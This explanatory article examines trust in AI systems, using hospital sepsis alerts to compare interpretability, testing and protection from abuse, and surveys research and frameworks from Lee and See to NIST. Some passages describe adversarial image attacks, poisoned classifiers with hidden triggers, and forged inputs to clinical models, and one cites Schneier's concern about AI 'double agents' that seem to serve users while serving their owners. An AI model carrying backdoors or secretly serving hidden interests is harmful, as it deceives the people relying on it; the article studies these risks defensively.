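# Trust in AI systems: why interpretability and safety are pursued together, and whether explanations should be required

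## What trust, interpretability and safety mean

Researchers in psychology, engineering, philosophy and law study trust in AI systems. They examine when people depend on software whose outputs they cannot fully check, and when people are right to do so. Most of this work tries either to make systems understandable, so that people can judge an output for themselves, or to protect systems and the people they affect from failure, attack and misuse. People disagree about whether both are needed before anyone can reasonably trust a system, and about whether the law should require explanations in fields such as medicine, credit and aviation.

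A hospital alert shows what is at issue. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and because early treatment matters, many American hospitals run software that scans patients' records and raises an alert when sepsis looks likely. A few years ago such an alert appeared for an elderly woman who had just arrived by ambulance at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. (In Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape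 hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient instead received a slow infusion of fluids.)

Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, and the alert may well have been correct. Hart objected to the fluids. To decide whether acting on the alert was justified, he might have wanted to know how often such alerts had been right for patients with kidney failure, or what in her record had set this one off. He might also have wanted assurance that the record was accurate and that nobody had tampered with it.

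### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Earlier authors had used the word for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In *Trust in automation*, a review that AI researchers still cite, Lee and See (2004) limited it to an attitude because behaviour has other causes. For example, an operator may trust a machine but leave it off for lack of time. Reliance is what a person does with an output, such as following, checking or overriding it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and those who run it, and consists of whatever justifies depending on them.

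*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that philosophers and psychologists agree on that last point, and that they also agree trust varies with the task. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed an intensive-care doctor who would trust a predictive tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

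A nurse can also rely on an alert without trusting it. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, drew blood from a patient after a sepsis alert that she thought was mistaken. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the Wall Street Journal, whose report is summarised in *Nurses vs. AI* from Becker's Hospital Review. The test came back negative. UC Davis responded that its protocols recommend such tests but don't require them. Under either account of the rules, a log of Beebe's actions would record that she complied, but not whether she trusted the alert. Trust and reliance also differed in the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026). Students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, largely because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously. If convenience drives reliance to that extent, better explanations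 may do little to reduce it.

Lee and See's central idea is that trust should match capability, and they advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They plot a person's trust against the system's capability. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match, while points above it represent overtrust and points below it distrust. Trust also needs resolution, meaning that it changes appreciably when capability does, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments. For example, a nurse with specific trust would give a sepsis alert less weight on a day when laboratory results were arriving late.

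A sepsis prediction model shows why greater trust would be the wrong target. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours, in two emergency departments in San Diego. The team set its threshold to catch 80% of cases, and in earlier testing at that setting about one alert in five was correct. Because most alerts would be wrong but some would be useful, the sensible response is to look at the patient rather than believe or dismiss every alert. The alert's menu allowed for this by letting nurses record that they suspected no infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor at once. They chose to notify a doctor about 55% of the time.

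After the hospitals introduced COMPOSER, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with a statistical projection of 11.4% for the same months without it. The study was not randomised, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant fall, so other causes could account for some or all of the difference. Still, the result makes it plausible that an alert can be worth having even if it is usually wrong.

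It also complicates the idea of appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. At the bedside, nobody yet knows whether the system is right. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that most studies use tasks with a verifiable answer, where researchers can score each acceptance or rejection, and that health questions are often hard to score this way.

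Lee and See group the grounds for trust under performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Features unrelated to these can also affect trust. In studies that Lee and See review, cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a website more, so a rise in trust does not show that a system has improved. Trust is warranted when it matches how trustworthy the system is and rests on evidence of that trustworthiness.

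Lee and See noted that the most reliable automation sometimes needs algorithms that are very hard to understand, and that people may then misjudge when to depend on it. They suggested that a simpler, less capable system might do better overall in some settings, but posed this as a question for research. Much of the later dispute over explanations is about that question.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse of automation

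The standard names for failures of reliance come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring the machine or let its output bias their decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers.

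Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and an alert catches 16 of them. If it also goes off for 64 of the 980 who do not, a false-positive rate of under 7%, then 64 of the 80 alerts are false. Staff who get four false alarms for every true one learn to ignore the alerts. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025) reports that hospital staff gave frequent false alarms and opacity among their reasons for distrusting sepsis software.

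Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to mean that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for the people who must work with it, leaving those people to do whatever tasks remain. The Henderson case looks like an example, because the protocol treated a prediction as an order and left no place for the nurse's examination of the patient.

In writing on AI safety, "misuse" now usually means people using a system to do harm, and "abuse" deliberate harm more generally. The discussion of safety below uses these newer meanings. "Overreliance" is the clearer name for what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse.

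### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency means openness about a system as a whole, including its purpose, data, tested performance and limits. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents a one-page "Model Facts" label for a sepsis model, based on food and drug labels. The label gives the model's test results and intended uses. It also warns staff not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, and not to let it assign treatment automatically. The label informs a nurse about the model in general, but doesn't explain why an alert has appeared for a particular patient.

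Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. An interpretable model is one whose computation they can follow directly. For example, anyone can trace a patient's path through a decision tree drawn on paper. A nurse with 25 years' experience recalls, in a University of California account, that nurses drew such trees for sepsis before hospitals had predictive software. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asks whether a person could step through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. By that standard, no type of model is inherently interpretable, because a very deep tree or a formula with thousands of terms may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

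COMPOSER is an opaque model, meaning that people cannot follow its computation even with full access to it. Its alerts still come with a list of "top reasons". The ability to give a person the reasons for a particular output in a form they can use is called explainability. For an opaque model, the reasons usually come from a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has produced its output. Feature attribution, a common kind of post hoc explanation, scores how much each input, such as heart rate or a blood test, contributed to the output.

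The explanation and the prediction are produced in different ways, so they may not match. Rahman and colleagues showed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses alerts for patients who were in fact deteriorating, each with explanations from two post hoc methods. For one patient, one method listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as the main factor, and the other omitted it. The first list was more plausible to a clinician but not necessarily more faithful, since a faithful explanation has to describe correctly what caused the model's output, whatever was wrong with the patient. The disagreement did not much trouble the clinicians, and six of them indicated that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. But every prediction in the exercise was correct, so the study did not test how they would respond to persuasive reasons for a false alarm, which is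 arguably the more important question.

Authors use all these words inconsistently. *Transparent AI* (2025) uses interpretability for the question of how a model functions internally, and explainability for the question of why it made a particular decision. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a similar difference but then treats the words as interchangeable. So did 7 of the 15 practitioners and academics interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, attributes the confusion to the intuitions of different disciplines. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats transparency as a property of systems and their governance and cites Lipton in support, but Lipton uses the word for the workings of a model, which is closer to interpretability as defined above. A claim that a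 product is "transparent" or "explainable" therefore means little unless it specifies which of these properties the product has.

### Safety and abuse

Safety means keeping the risk of harm from error, attack or misuse acceptably low. Testing does not always reveal errors. Both Lipton and Sendak et al. recount the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have endangered the patients with asthma.

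Protection from abuse is the part of safety that deals with deliberate harm, including attacks on the system itself. Someone with access to a hospital's records could alter the values that reach a sepsis model to trigger or suppress alerts. Lipton gives examples from other fields: researchers have made image classifiers fail by changing pictures in ways no person would notice, and borrowers can raise their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. FICO, the company behind the scores, had chosen a simple type of model partly for its interpretability. Knowing how a score works helps someone gaming it as much as it helps an honest applicant, so making a system easier to understand can conflict with protecting it from abuse.

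People can also use a system to harm others. An insurer that obtained sepsis risk scores could use them to avoid expensive patients, and a manager could search the log of nurses' responses for grounds to discipline them. Both could happen even if the model worked perfectly, so improving its accuracy would not prevent them.

Robustness means keeping performance when inputs are unusual, shifted or deliberately altered. COMPOSER marks a case as "indeterminate" when the patient's data differ too much from its training data. Its developers credit this step with a 75% cut in false alarms. The check is meant to catch typing errors and unfamiliar patients, but a forged record that resembled an ordinary patient's would presumably pass. The cause of a failure also matters to users. Lee and See cite an experiment in which sabotage affected people's trust differently from hardware or software faults.

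Human oversight means the arrangements that let a responsible person understand, question, override or stop a system. In Henderson, it worked only because a physician happened to be within earshot.

Human-centred design starts with the people who will use a system or be affected by it, involves them while it can still be changed, and tests it against their needs and working conditions. COMPOSER's developers surveyed nurses, revised the alert in response, and had physicians review its outputs in a silent trial before nurses saw any of them. Several published frameworks extend this approach to AI in general, with both understanding and protection as goals.

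### Two separate questions

Warranted trust in a model may require understanding and protecting it as well as measuring its accuracy. Lipton noted that people care about which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If trust were only confidence that a model will perform well, Lipton argued, a sufficiently accurate model would earn it and interpretability would serve no purpose. Protection matters too, because a test record describes the system as it was when someone tested it, and an attacker may have changed it since.

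An explainability requirement is a rule that permits a system for a given purpose only if someone can explain its outputs. The question is whether to impose one where the stakes are high. A person can believe that nurses need to understand sepsis alerts and still oppose such a rule, because they think a good label and proper training serve nurses better than a list of reasons on each alert. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) leans towards this view, saying that clinicians need to know what a risk threshold means and to expect false positives, but not how the model was built. A person can also favour the rule for reasons that have little to do with trust, for instance because patients and borrowers cannot contest a decision without knowing its basis. An argument about trust can also leave out the harm a rule might do. If COMPOSER did save lives in San Diego, some of those lives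 would have been lost under a requirement that kept it off the wards until someone could explain its outputs faithfully.

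## The argument that trust needs both transparency and protection from abuse

The argument starts from an account of when trust is warranted, given in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020). The paper calls anything specific that a person expects of a system a "contract". A nurse might expect a sepsis alert to catch most cases, to work equally well for men and women, or to keep patients' data private, and could reasonably trust it to do one of these but not another. Trusting a system with a contract means believing that it can keep the contract and accepting the risk that it won't.

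Trust is warranted if it comes from the system's actual ability to keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If trust stays the same, something else must have caused it, such as a polished interface. A nurse who trusts an excellent alert because it looks good may come to no harm, but would have trusted a poor alert just as much if it looked the same.

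Keeping a contract is also different from being accurate overall. Suppose a sepsis model is right about 90% of patients under 60 and 10% of older patients, and the two groups are the same size. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin, but its errors are predictable, so a nurse who knows the pattern can follow its predictions for younger patients and reverse them for older ones. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar example about credit scoring to argue that trusting a model to be correct means knowing where it is likely to be correct.

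They describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from correctly understanding how a system reasons and finding that it matches one's own idea of good reasoning. A layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree for sepsis and still gain no intrinsic trust, because they don't know which branches make medical sense. Extrinsic trust comes from how the system behaves, as shown by test results, its record in use, or the judgment of an expert who has examined it. This trust is warranted only if the evaluation is sound, which means that the test cases resemble future ones, conditions stay stable, and the measurements capture what the contract promises. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* adapts this division to medicine under the names internal and external trustworthiness.

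### The argument in steps

Jacovi and colleagues do not themselves conclude that trust needs both transparency and protection. They list explainability and resilience to attack among many possible contracts, which they take from European Commission guidelines. Getting from their definition to the conclusion takes several further steps:

1. Trust in a system is warranted only if it depends on the system's actual ability to keep a stated contract.
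2. People cannot observe that ability directly. Their trust can depend on it only through evidence about how the system works or behaves, so someone has to provide that evidence in a form they can understand.
3. In a high-stakes use, the contract has to hold for as long as the system is in use, even if somebody attacks the system or tries to turn it against the people it is meant to serve.
4. Evidence about a system does not stop an attack, and protection from attack is no evidence that the system was any good to begin with.
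5. Warranted trust in a high-stakes use therefore needs both transparency and protection from abuse.

The demand for evidence in step 2 is the most contestable part of the argument. The weak reading, which is hard to deny, requires only openness about the system as a whole, and Sendak and colleagues' label partly provides this. The strong reading also requires interpretability, and that needs a separate defence.

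Someone could also reject step 3 by narrowing the contract. A hospital might promise only that its alert works when the patient's record is genuine. But a nurse at the bedside usually can't check that, so the promise would be of little use to her.

Even if every step of the argument holds, transparency and protection are necessary but not sufficient for warranted trust. A well-documented, well-protected model may still be inaccurate. People should then distrust it, and openness about its test results helps them do so.

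### How each half fails alone

The table below applies the argument to a sepsis alert. The details are invented.

| | Protected from abuse | Not protected from abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Nurses know what set off the alert and how often such alerts are right, and the readings are genuine. They have good grounds to trust the alert, or to distrust it if its record is poor. | Nurses see that a low blood pressure reading set off the alert, but somebody has altered the reading. The explanation is faithful and the alert is still wrong. |
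| Not understandable | Nobody has tampered with anything, but the model treats a doctor's order for a certain blood test as a sign of sepsis. Nurses mistake the alert for an independent opinion, when it mostly repeats what the doctor already suspected. | Nurses cannot tell a sound alert from a mistaken or forged one. They can obey all of them or ignore all of them. |

An explanation can give some protection against forged inputs when people can check those inputs themselves, so the case of the altered blood pressure reading is less hopeless than the argument implies. If the explanation identifies that reading, the nurse knows which measurement to repeat, and a second measurement would expose the forgery.

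A protected but opaque model is not always a failure either. An analyst could discover that the model depends on blood test orders by comparing the times of orders and alerts, without looking inside it. COMPOSER's results in San Diego, though uncertain, suggest that good evidence about a model's behaviour can sometimes make up for not understanding how it computes its output.

### Why applied researchers pair the two

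Applied researchers also have practical reasons to work on understanding and protection together. For example, the same hidden shortcut can cause both mistakes and vulnerabilities. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) cites an image model that recognised chocolate sauce by the spoons that often appeared beside it. Such a model is likely to miss sauce with no spoon nearby, and anyone who knew about the shortcut could fool the model on purpose by adding a spoon.

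Another reason is that tools for looking inside a model can reveal how an attack works. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes one such tool for image classifiers, built by the Polo Club of Data Science, Duen Horng (Polo) Chau's research group at Georgia Tech. In the attacks it covers, an attacker adds a change *δ* to a picture *x* so that the model *M* gives a label *t* of the attacker's choosing: *M*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. The size of *δ* must stay below a limit *ε*, the attack's strength, and at low strengths people may not notice any change.

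Bluff compares how the model's artificial neurons respond to ordinary pictures and to attacked ones. For each neuron, it finds the strongest response within each picture and takes the median over all the pictures in a set. It then subtracts the median for ordinary pictures from the median for attacked ones to measure how much the attack excited or suppressed that neuron. In one example, an attack made the model label giant pandas as armadillos. The attack excited a neuron that normally responds to brown birds, which are small, round and brown like armadillos, and then others that respond to scales and bumps.

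In another example, an attack made a model misclassify images of venomous diamondback snakes as vine snakes, partly by activating neurons that respond to blue, although vine snakes are green. A weak version of the attack activated more of these unexpected neurons than a strong version. Das and colleagues suggest that engineers might defend a model by blocking the neural pathways that attacks use. Their examples explain particular attacks on one model, and do not show that the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it and looked for another pathway.

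The two kinds of work also share funders. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme on explainable AI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes its aim as creating systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. Matt Turek of DARPA later summarised the results in slides on *Explainable AI (XAI)* and *Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. The programme's user studies had involved 12,700 people, and it had also worked on sabotaged models with TrojAI, a programme run by the intelligence agencies' research arm.

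The saboteurs "poison" a classifier during training so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as a coloured patch in a picture, appears in the input. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used an explanation tool to produce altered pictures that hinted at possible triggers, which a person then tested. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated detection systems working alone, but gives no figures.

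DARPA still funds transparency and protection from abuse together through its AI Forge programme, which covers interpretability, resistance to attack, and "AI control", meaning safeguards that are supposed to hold even if a model behaves badly. DARPA (2026) says the programme will complement commercial research. The combination comes from America's AI Action Plan, a White House document of July 2025, which called for DARPA to run such a programme with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Science Foundation.

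This is good evidence that the two fields share tools and problems, but it bears only indirectly on whether a nurse's trust needs both transparency and protection from abuse. Bluff and the trigger-finding tool mainly help people who build or test models, and no nurse would use them during a shift. If a nurse trusts a sepsis model because specialists inspected it and vouched for it, her trust is extrinsic, however well the specialists understand the model.

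### Whether testing is enough

Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that being able to run a model at will is both. Shen distinguishes several levels of access. At the lowest, people don't know the model exists. At the next, they know about it but can try it only in limited ways. Above that, they can run it on any data they like, and at the highest level they can also see how it works. Trust concerns what a model will do, and running the model on suitable data shows what it does. Doctors, for example, already trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

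Insight without testing, on the other hand, is rarely enough. Programmers test complex software as well as reading the code, and regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work. Shen expresses the trustworthiness of a model as a probability:

*P*(the model keeps the contract | *B*)

Here *B* stands for all the available "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs evidence with a conclusion about how the model behaves. A test result is one kind of certificate, and a finding about the model's inner workings is another. If developers have to choose between making the model easy to understand and making the certificates easy to understand, Shen would rather they chose the certificates.

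One reply is that being able to run a model at will is enough only in principle. Shen grants that in practice this may take enormous effort, and that looking inside the model has some advantages. It needs less data, and it can help people who sense that a model is unfair but can't yet define the unfairness precisely enough to test for it. It is especially good at revealing faults, though much less good at showing that a model will succeed. Someone who learns that a model relies on spoons, for example, can predict where it will fail without collecting any new photographs.

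Sabotage makes the practical difficulty worse. A hospital could run a poisoned sepsis model on a million ordinary records without ever hitting the trigger. Being able to run a model at will therefore gives little assurance unless the testers also know how to search for inputs that fool it. This does not refute Shen, who counts such a deliberate search as a form of testing.

Loi and a colleague at ETH Zurich (2022) link explainability to an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", in which trusting a system roughly means relying on it without monitoring it. On this view, an explanation supports trust if it helps justify monitoring the system less closely. Until a hospital has that justification, its nurses have to check each alert individually, which they cannot do with a test record alone.

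Shen's argument also doesn't weaken the case for protection, and arguably depends on protection. Shen argues partly that evidence about a model's behaviour stays valid because the model is a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input. This holds only if nobody has changed the model since it was tested, and it doesn't help if somebody enters a false blood pressure reading.

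Shen's objection therefore defeats the strong reading of step 2, at least as a general rule that users must understand a model's computation before they can trust it. It doesn't defeat the weak reading, because nurses can't run a sepsis model at will and need somebody else to test it and tell them what the tests found.

### Whether "trust" is the right word

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects that people can only rely on AI, not trust it. People who trust someone to do something are confident that the person will do it, believe the person is competent to do it, and are vulnerable if it doesn't happen. AI can meet these conditions. But trust also involves the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that the other person acts out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. A lift that breaks down disappoints the people waiting for it but does not betray them. Similarly, women may rely on a sexist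 employer to treat them properly because he fears the law, but they do not trust him. Ryan treats AI like the lift because it has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* draws the same conclusion for medicine.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Ryan uses "reliance" to mean an attitude close to what Lee and See call trust, not the behaviour of following or overriding an output. Anyone persuaded by Ryan can replace "warranted trust" with "justified reliance" without changing the argument's steps. Under either term, people who depend on a sepsis alert need evidence that it works and protection from anyone who would corrupt it.

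Some philosophers also reject Ryan's requirement of goodwill. *Beyond the algorithm* describes an account by Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. In their view, an artificial system can have obligations of a kind, which come from the purpose its designers gave it and from its history of performing a function successfully. Goodwill can add to trustworthiness but is not essential to it. Ryan could reply that such obligations belong to the designers.

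Ryan's worry about responsibility matters more in practice. If a hospital describes its alert as trustworthy, staff and patients may blame the software for a bad outcome and overlook the people who bought it, set its threshold and wrote the protocol. Ryan allows that people can trust the individuals and organisations behind AI. Users of eBay, for example, rely on its software but trust the company to deal with fraud. On this view, if an AI system does harm, its developers or users have breached that trust by failing to take adequate precautions. This suggests that the argument should also require transparency about who is responsible for a system and give particular people the duty of protecting it.

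### Whether institutions can replace understanding

In *AI and Trust*, security technologist Schneier (2025) argues that the trust that matters comes from society's rules and their enforcement. He separates interpersonal trust, which depends on morals and reputation, from social trust, which depends on laws and security technologies that make strangers behave predictably. Asking a friend to deliver a parcel relies on interpersonal trust, while paying the post office to do it relies on social trust. Safety codes let people board planes and buy medicines without studying either.

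In the case of the sepsis alert, this seems to be an argument against asking nurses to understand the software. They don't audit the hospital's drug suppliers, and perhaps they shouldn't have to audit its software either. Schneier also thinks that companies will exploit people's personal trust in AI by building "double agents" that seem to work for the user while serving their owners. Explanations would not prevent this if they came from the same company.

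But institutions need a source of evidence. Schneier wants people to understand an AI's behaviour, limitations, training and biases, and wants the AI to be secure against hacking. He calls for transparency laws and minimum security standards. A regulator who approves a sepsis model needs to know how it performs and whether outsiders can tamper with it. The regulator, rather than the nurse, then has to understand the model, and the regulator's approval gives the nurse extrinsic grounds for trust.

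Schneier's treatment of security also strengthens the case for protection, because people have reason to doubt even an accurate system if nobody can guarantee that it hasn't been hacked. Schneier defines integrity to include the accuracy and completeness of data from the moment of collection, so failing to guarantee integrity is a breach even if nobody has tampered with the data. By that standard, a mistyped blood pressure reading and a forged one are both integrity failures, and a hospital that checks the source of every reading guards against both.

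The objection does expose a gap in the argument. If an insurer obtained sepsis scores lawfully, neither better security nor a clearer explanation would stop it from using them to turn patients away. Only a rule against that use, with penalties large enough to deter insurers, would protect the patients. Protection from abuse therefore requires law and enforcement as well as engineering.

### When openness helps attackers

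Openness also conflicts with protection in cases other than credit scores. The attack that Das and colleagues studied uses a model's internal calculations to decide how to change each pixel, so an attacker with a full copy of the model can apply it directly. Explanations can also leak information, some of which helps people copy a model or learn about its training data.

In the work on poisoned classifiers, the explanation tool helped people find hidden triggers, but the research also showed that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger. According to Turek, this implies that people other than the original saboteur could exploit a poisoned model. Someone who can use such a tool to find a weakness in a hospital's model may also be able to exploit it.

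One response is to give different people different amounts of access. A hospital could publish its model's purpose, test results and known limits, let regulators and independent testers examine the model itself, and withhold from everyone else the details most useful for an attack. Schneier proposes something similar for "public models", which universities, nonprofit groups or governments would build and anyone could use. Such a medical model might learn from everyone's health records while those records stayed private. These arrangements provide the openness that the weak reading of step 2 requires, but patients and nurses still have to rely on what the testers tell them. The testers' competence and independence from the hospital and the vendor therefore matter as much as what they find inside the model.

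## How human-centred design frameworks state the two requirements

If nurses have to rely on what testers tell them about a sepsis alert, somebody has to decide what the testers look for, what they tell the nurses, and who is responsible for the result. Designers, standards bodies and government advisers have written frameworks to guide these decisions, usually labelled human-centred or trustworthy AI. Nearly all cover both interpretability and safety, but they differ in how they connect the two and in how thoroughly they cover deliberate attacks.

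### Control alongside automation

For decades, engineers ranked automation on a single scale, with each step up taking some control away from the person. In Sheridan and Verplank's widely cited ten-level version from 1978, the computer gives no help at level one, at level five it carries out a suggestion if a person approves, and at level ten it decides everything itself. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replaces the single scale with a grid that has human control on one axis and automation on the other, and argues that good design can often increase both.

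Shneiderman argues mostly from examples. A phone camera sets the focus and corrects for shaking hands, but the photographer sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to move the focus. In his account, this works because people can see the machine's state, get feedback on each action, and undo it. Understanding the machine matters here mainly because it helps people control it.

Pain relief after surgery illustrates all four corners of the grid. A morphine drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine that chose doses from sensor readings would add automation but leave the patient out, and its sensors could not measure the patient's pain. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control, but it needs a lock that blocks further doses for six to ten minutes. Shneiderman's preferred pump combines the trigger with software that adapts doses to the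 patient and prevents overdoses. Patients can find out why it limits their medication, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps and review failures. The example covers overdoses and power cuts, but not tampering with the pump.

Some systems belong elsewhere on the grid. Airbags have to inflate too quickly for anyone to intervene, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. Too much human control lets people make fatal mistakes, which is why aircraft block reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear registers the ground. Too much automation is also dangerous. Shneiderman's main example is MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice. MCAS depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. The pilots therefore neither understood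 the system nor had protection from its failure, even though nobody had attacked the aircraft.

A sepsis alert's position on the grid depends on the hospital as well as the software. Nurses have little control if a protocol turns the alert into an order for fluids, as in Henderson, but they had more with COMPOSER, which gave them a menu of responses.

But the axes have no units, and Shneiderman leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research. Without them, readers place the same things differently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low control, whereas Shneiderman gives spell-checking as an example of automation that preserves control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats high automation with low control as a problem in itself, although Shneiderman puts airbags and pacemakers in that category. The grid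 is useful for challenging the assumption that more automation must mean less control, but a hospital could not use it to check whether its nurses have enough control.

### Practices for teams, organisations and industries

Shneiderman also describes what people around a system should do. Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, lists 15 practices, five for each of three groups:

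- **Teams** should keep audit trails, follow software engineering workflows, verify and validate the system, test for bias, and build explainable user interfaces.
- **Organisations** should show leadership commitment to safety, hire and train for it, report failures and near misses, set up internal review boards, and follow industry standards.
- **Industries** should have independent oversight from regulators, auditors, insurers, civil society groups, and professional and research bodies.

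In this scheme, technical practices make a system reliable, management makes it safe, and independent oversight makes it trustworthy. The third claim fits the argument about extrinsic trust, because most people will know a system only through someone else's examination of it.

Several of the practices come from aviation. An audit trail, like a flight data recorder, keeps a record that investigators can use to reconstruct a failure or near miss. For a sepsis alert, it might hold the readings that reached the model, the resulting score, and what the nurse did next. This could help investigators explain a mistaken alert or detect a forged reading, so the record serves both understanding and protection. A manager could also misuse it to discipline nurses.

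In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman borrows the idea of incident reporting from the US aviation and drug regulators, and cites the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, as a model of independent oversight. He likes the idea of a "National Algorithms Safety Board" but thinks it more realistic to strengthen existing agencies' capacity to investigate AI failures.

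The essay supports explanations that help people understand decisions and challenge unfair ones. But Shneiderman thinks it is even better to prevent the need for explanations by giving users visual displays that let them follow a process as it unfolds. A sepsis display could show a patient's risk score and vital signs changing over a shift, so that an alert would not come as a surprise. However, a nurse who saw the score rise might still want to know why.

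None of the 15 practices explicitly addresses security. Shneiderman mentions that malicious people can manipulate recommendation software and suggests that better user control could limit this, but he lists cybersecurity only among "still broader goals". A hospital that adopted every practice might discover a forged blood pressure reading when it reviewed its audit trail, but it would have no specific instruction to keep forgers out.

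### Where the EU and NIST lists put understanding and protection

Official lists address attacks more directly. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent High-Level Expert Group, describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group called each component necessary but not sufficient (as reproduced in The IT Law Wiki). The argument that trust needs both transparency and protection likewise treats neither as enough alone.

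The group started from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. It derived seven requirements from them: transparency; accountability; technical robustness and safety; human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; environmental and societal well-being; and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The Commission took up these requirements the same day in a communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

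Understanding appears both as the principle of explicability and as the requirement of transparency, which includes explainability. Protection also appears at both levels, in the principle of preventing harm, which includes preventing malicious use, and in the requirement of technical robustness and safety, which includes resilience to attack.

The group qualified its demand for explanations, accepting that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In those cases, makers may have to offer alternatives, such as records that let auditors trace a decision and open communication about what the system can do. How much explanation people need depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. In effect, the group always asks for openness about the system as a whole, and for an explanation of each output where possible. The guidelines are not binding,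 unlike the EU AI Act that followed them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a comparable list in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which it intended as a voluntary framework for organisations of any size in any sector. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: safe; valid and reliable; fair, with harmful bias managed; privacy-enhanced; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; and accountable and transparent.

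NIST nearly reverses the earlier definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability". It uses "explainability" for the mechanisms by which a system operates and "interpretability" for what an output means to the person using it. A vendor could therefore provide explainability in NIST's sense by describing how its model works in general, without telling a nurse who asked for an explanation why a particular patient set off the alert.

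NIST is more specific than Shneiderman about attacks. Its concerns include inputs designed to fool a model, poisoned training data, and theft of models or data, and its account of resilience covers abuse and misuse. It develops the details elsewhere. In November, NIST (2026) invited comments on a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and the defences against them.

NIST also says that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or insecure, but that it is hard to determine whether an opaque system is accurate or secure, especially as it changes over time. It describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and calls several combinations undesirable, including systems that are accurate but opaque, and systems that are secure and transparent but inaccurate.

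If so, COMPOSER is undesirable in one respect, even though it may have saved lives. But NIST wants hospitals to weigh such a system's characteristics together with its risks, costs and benefits, and doesn't say they should reject it. It expects trade-offs. Making a model interpretable may reduce accuracy or privacy. For instance, an explanation that pointed to similar past patients might reveal who they were. Protecting privacy may also reduce accuracy when data are scarce. According to NIST, analysis can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at stake, and whoever makes it should do so openly and be able to justify it.

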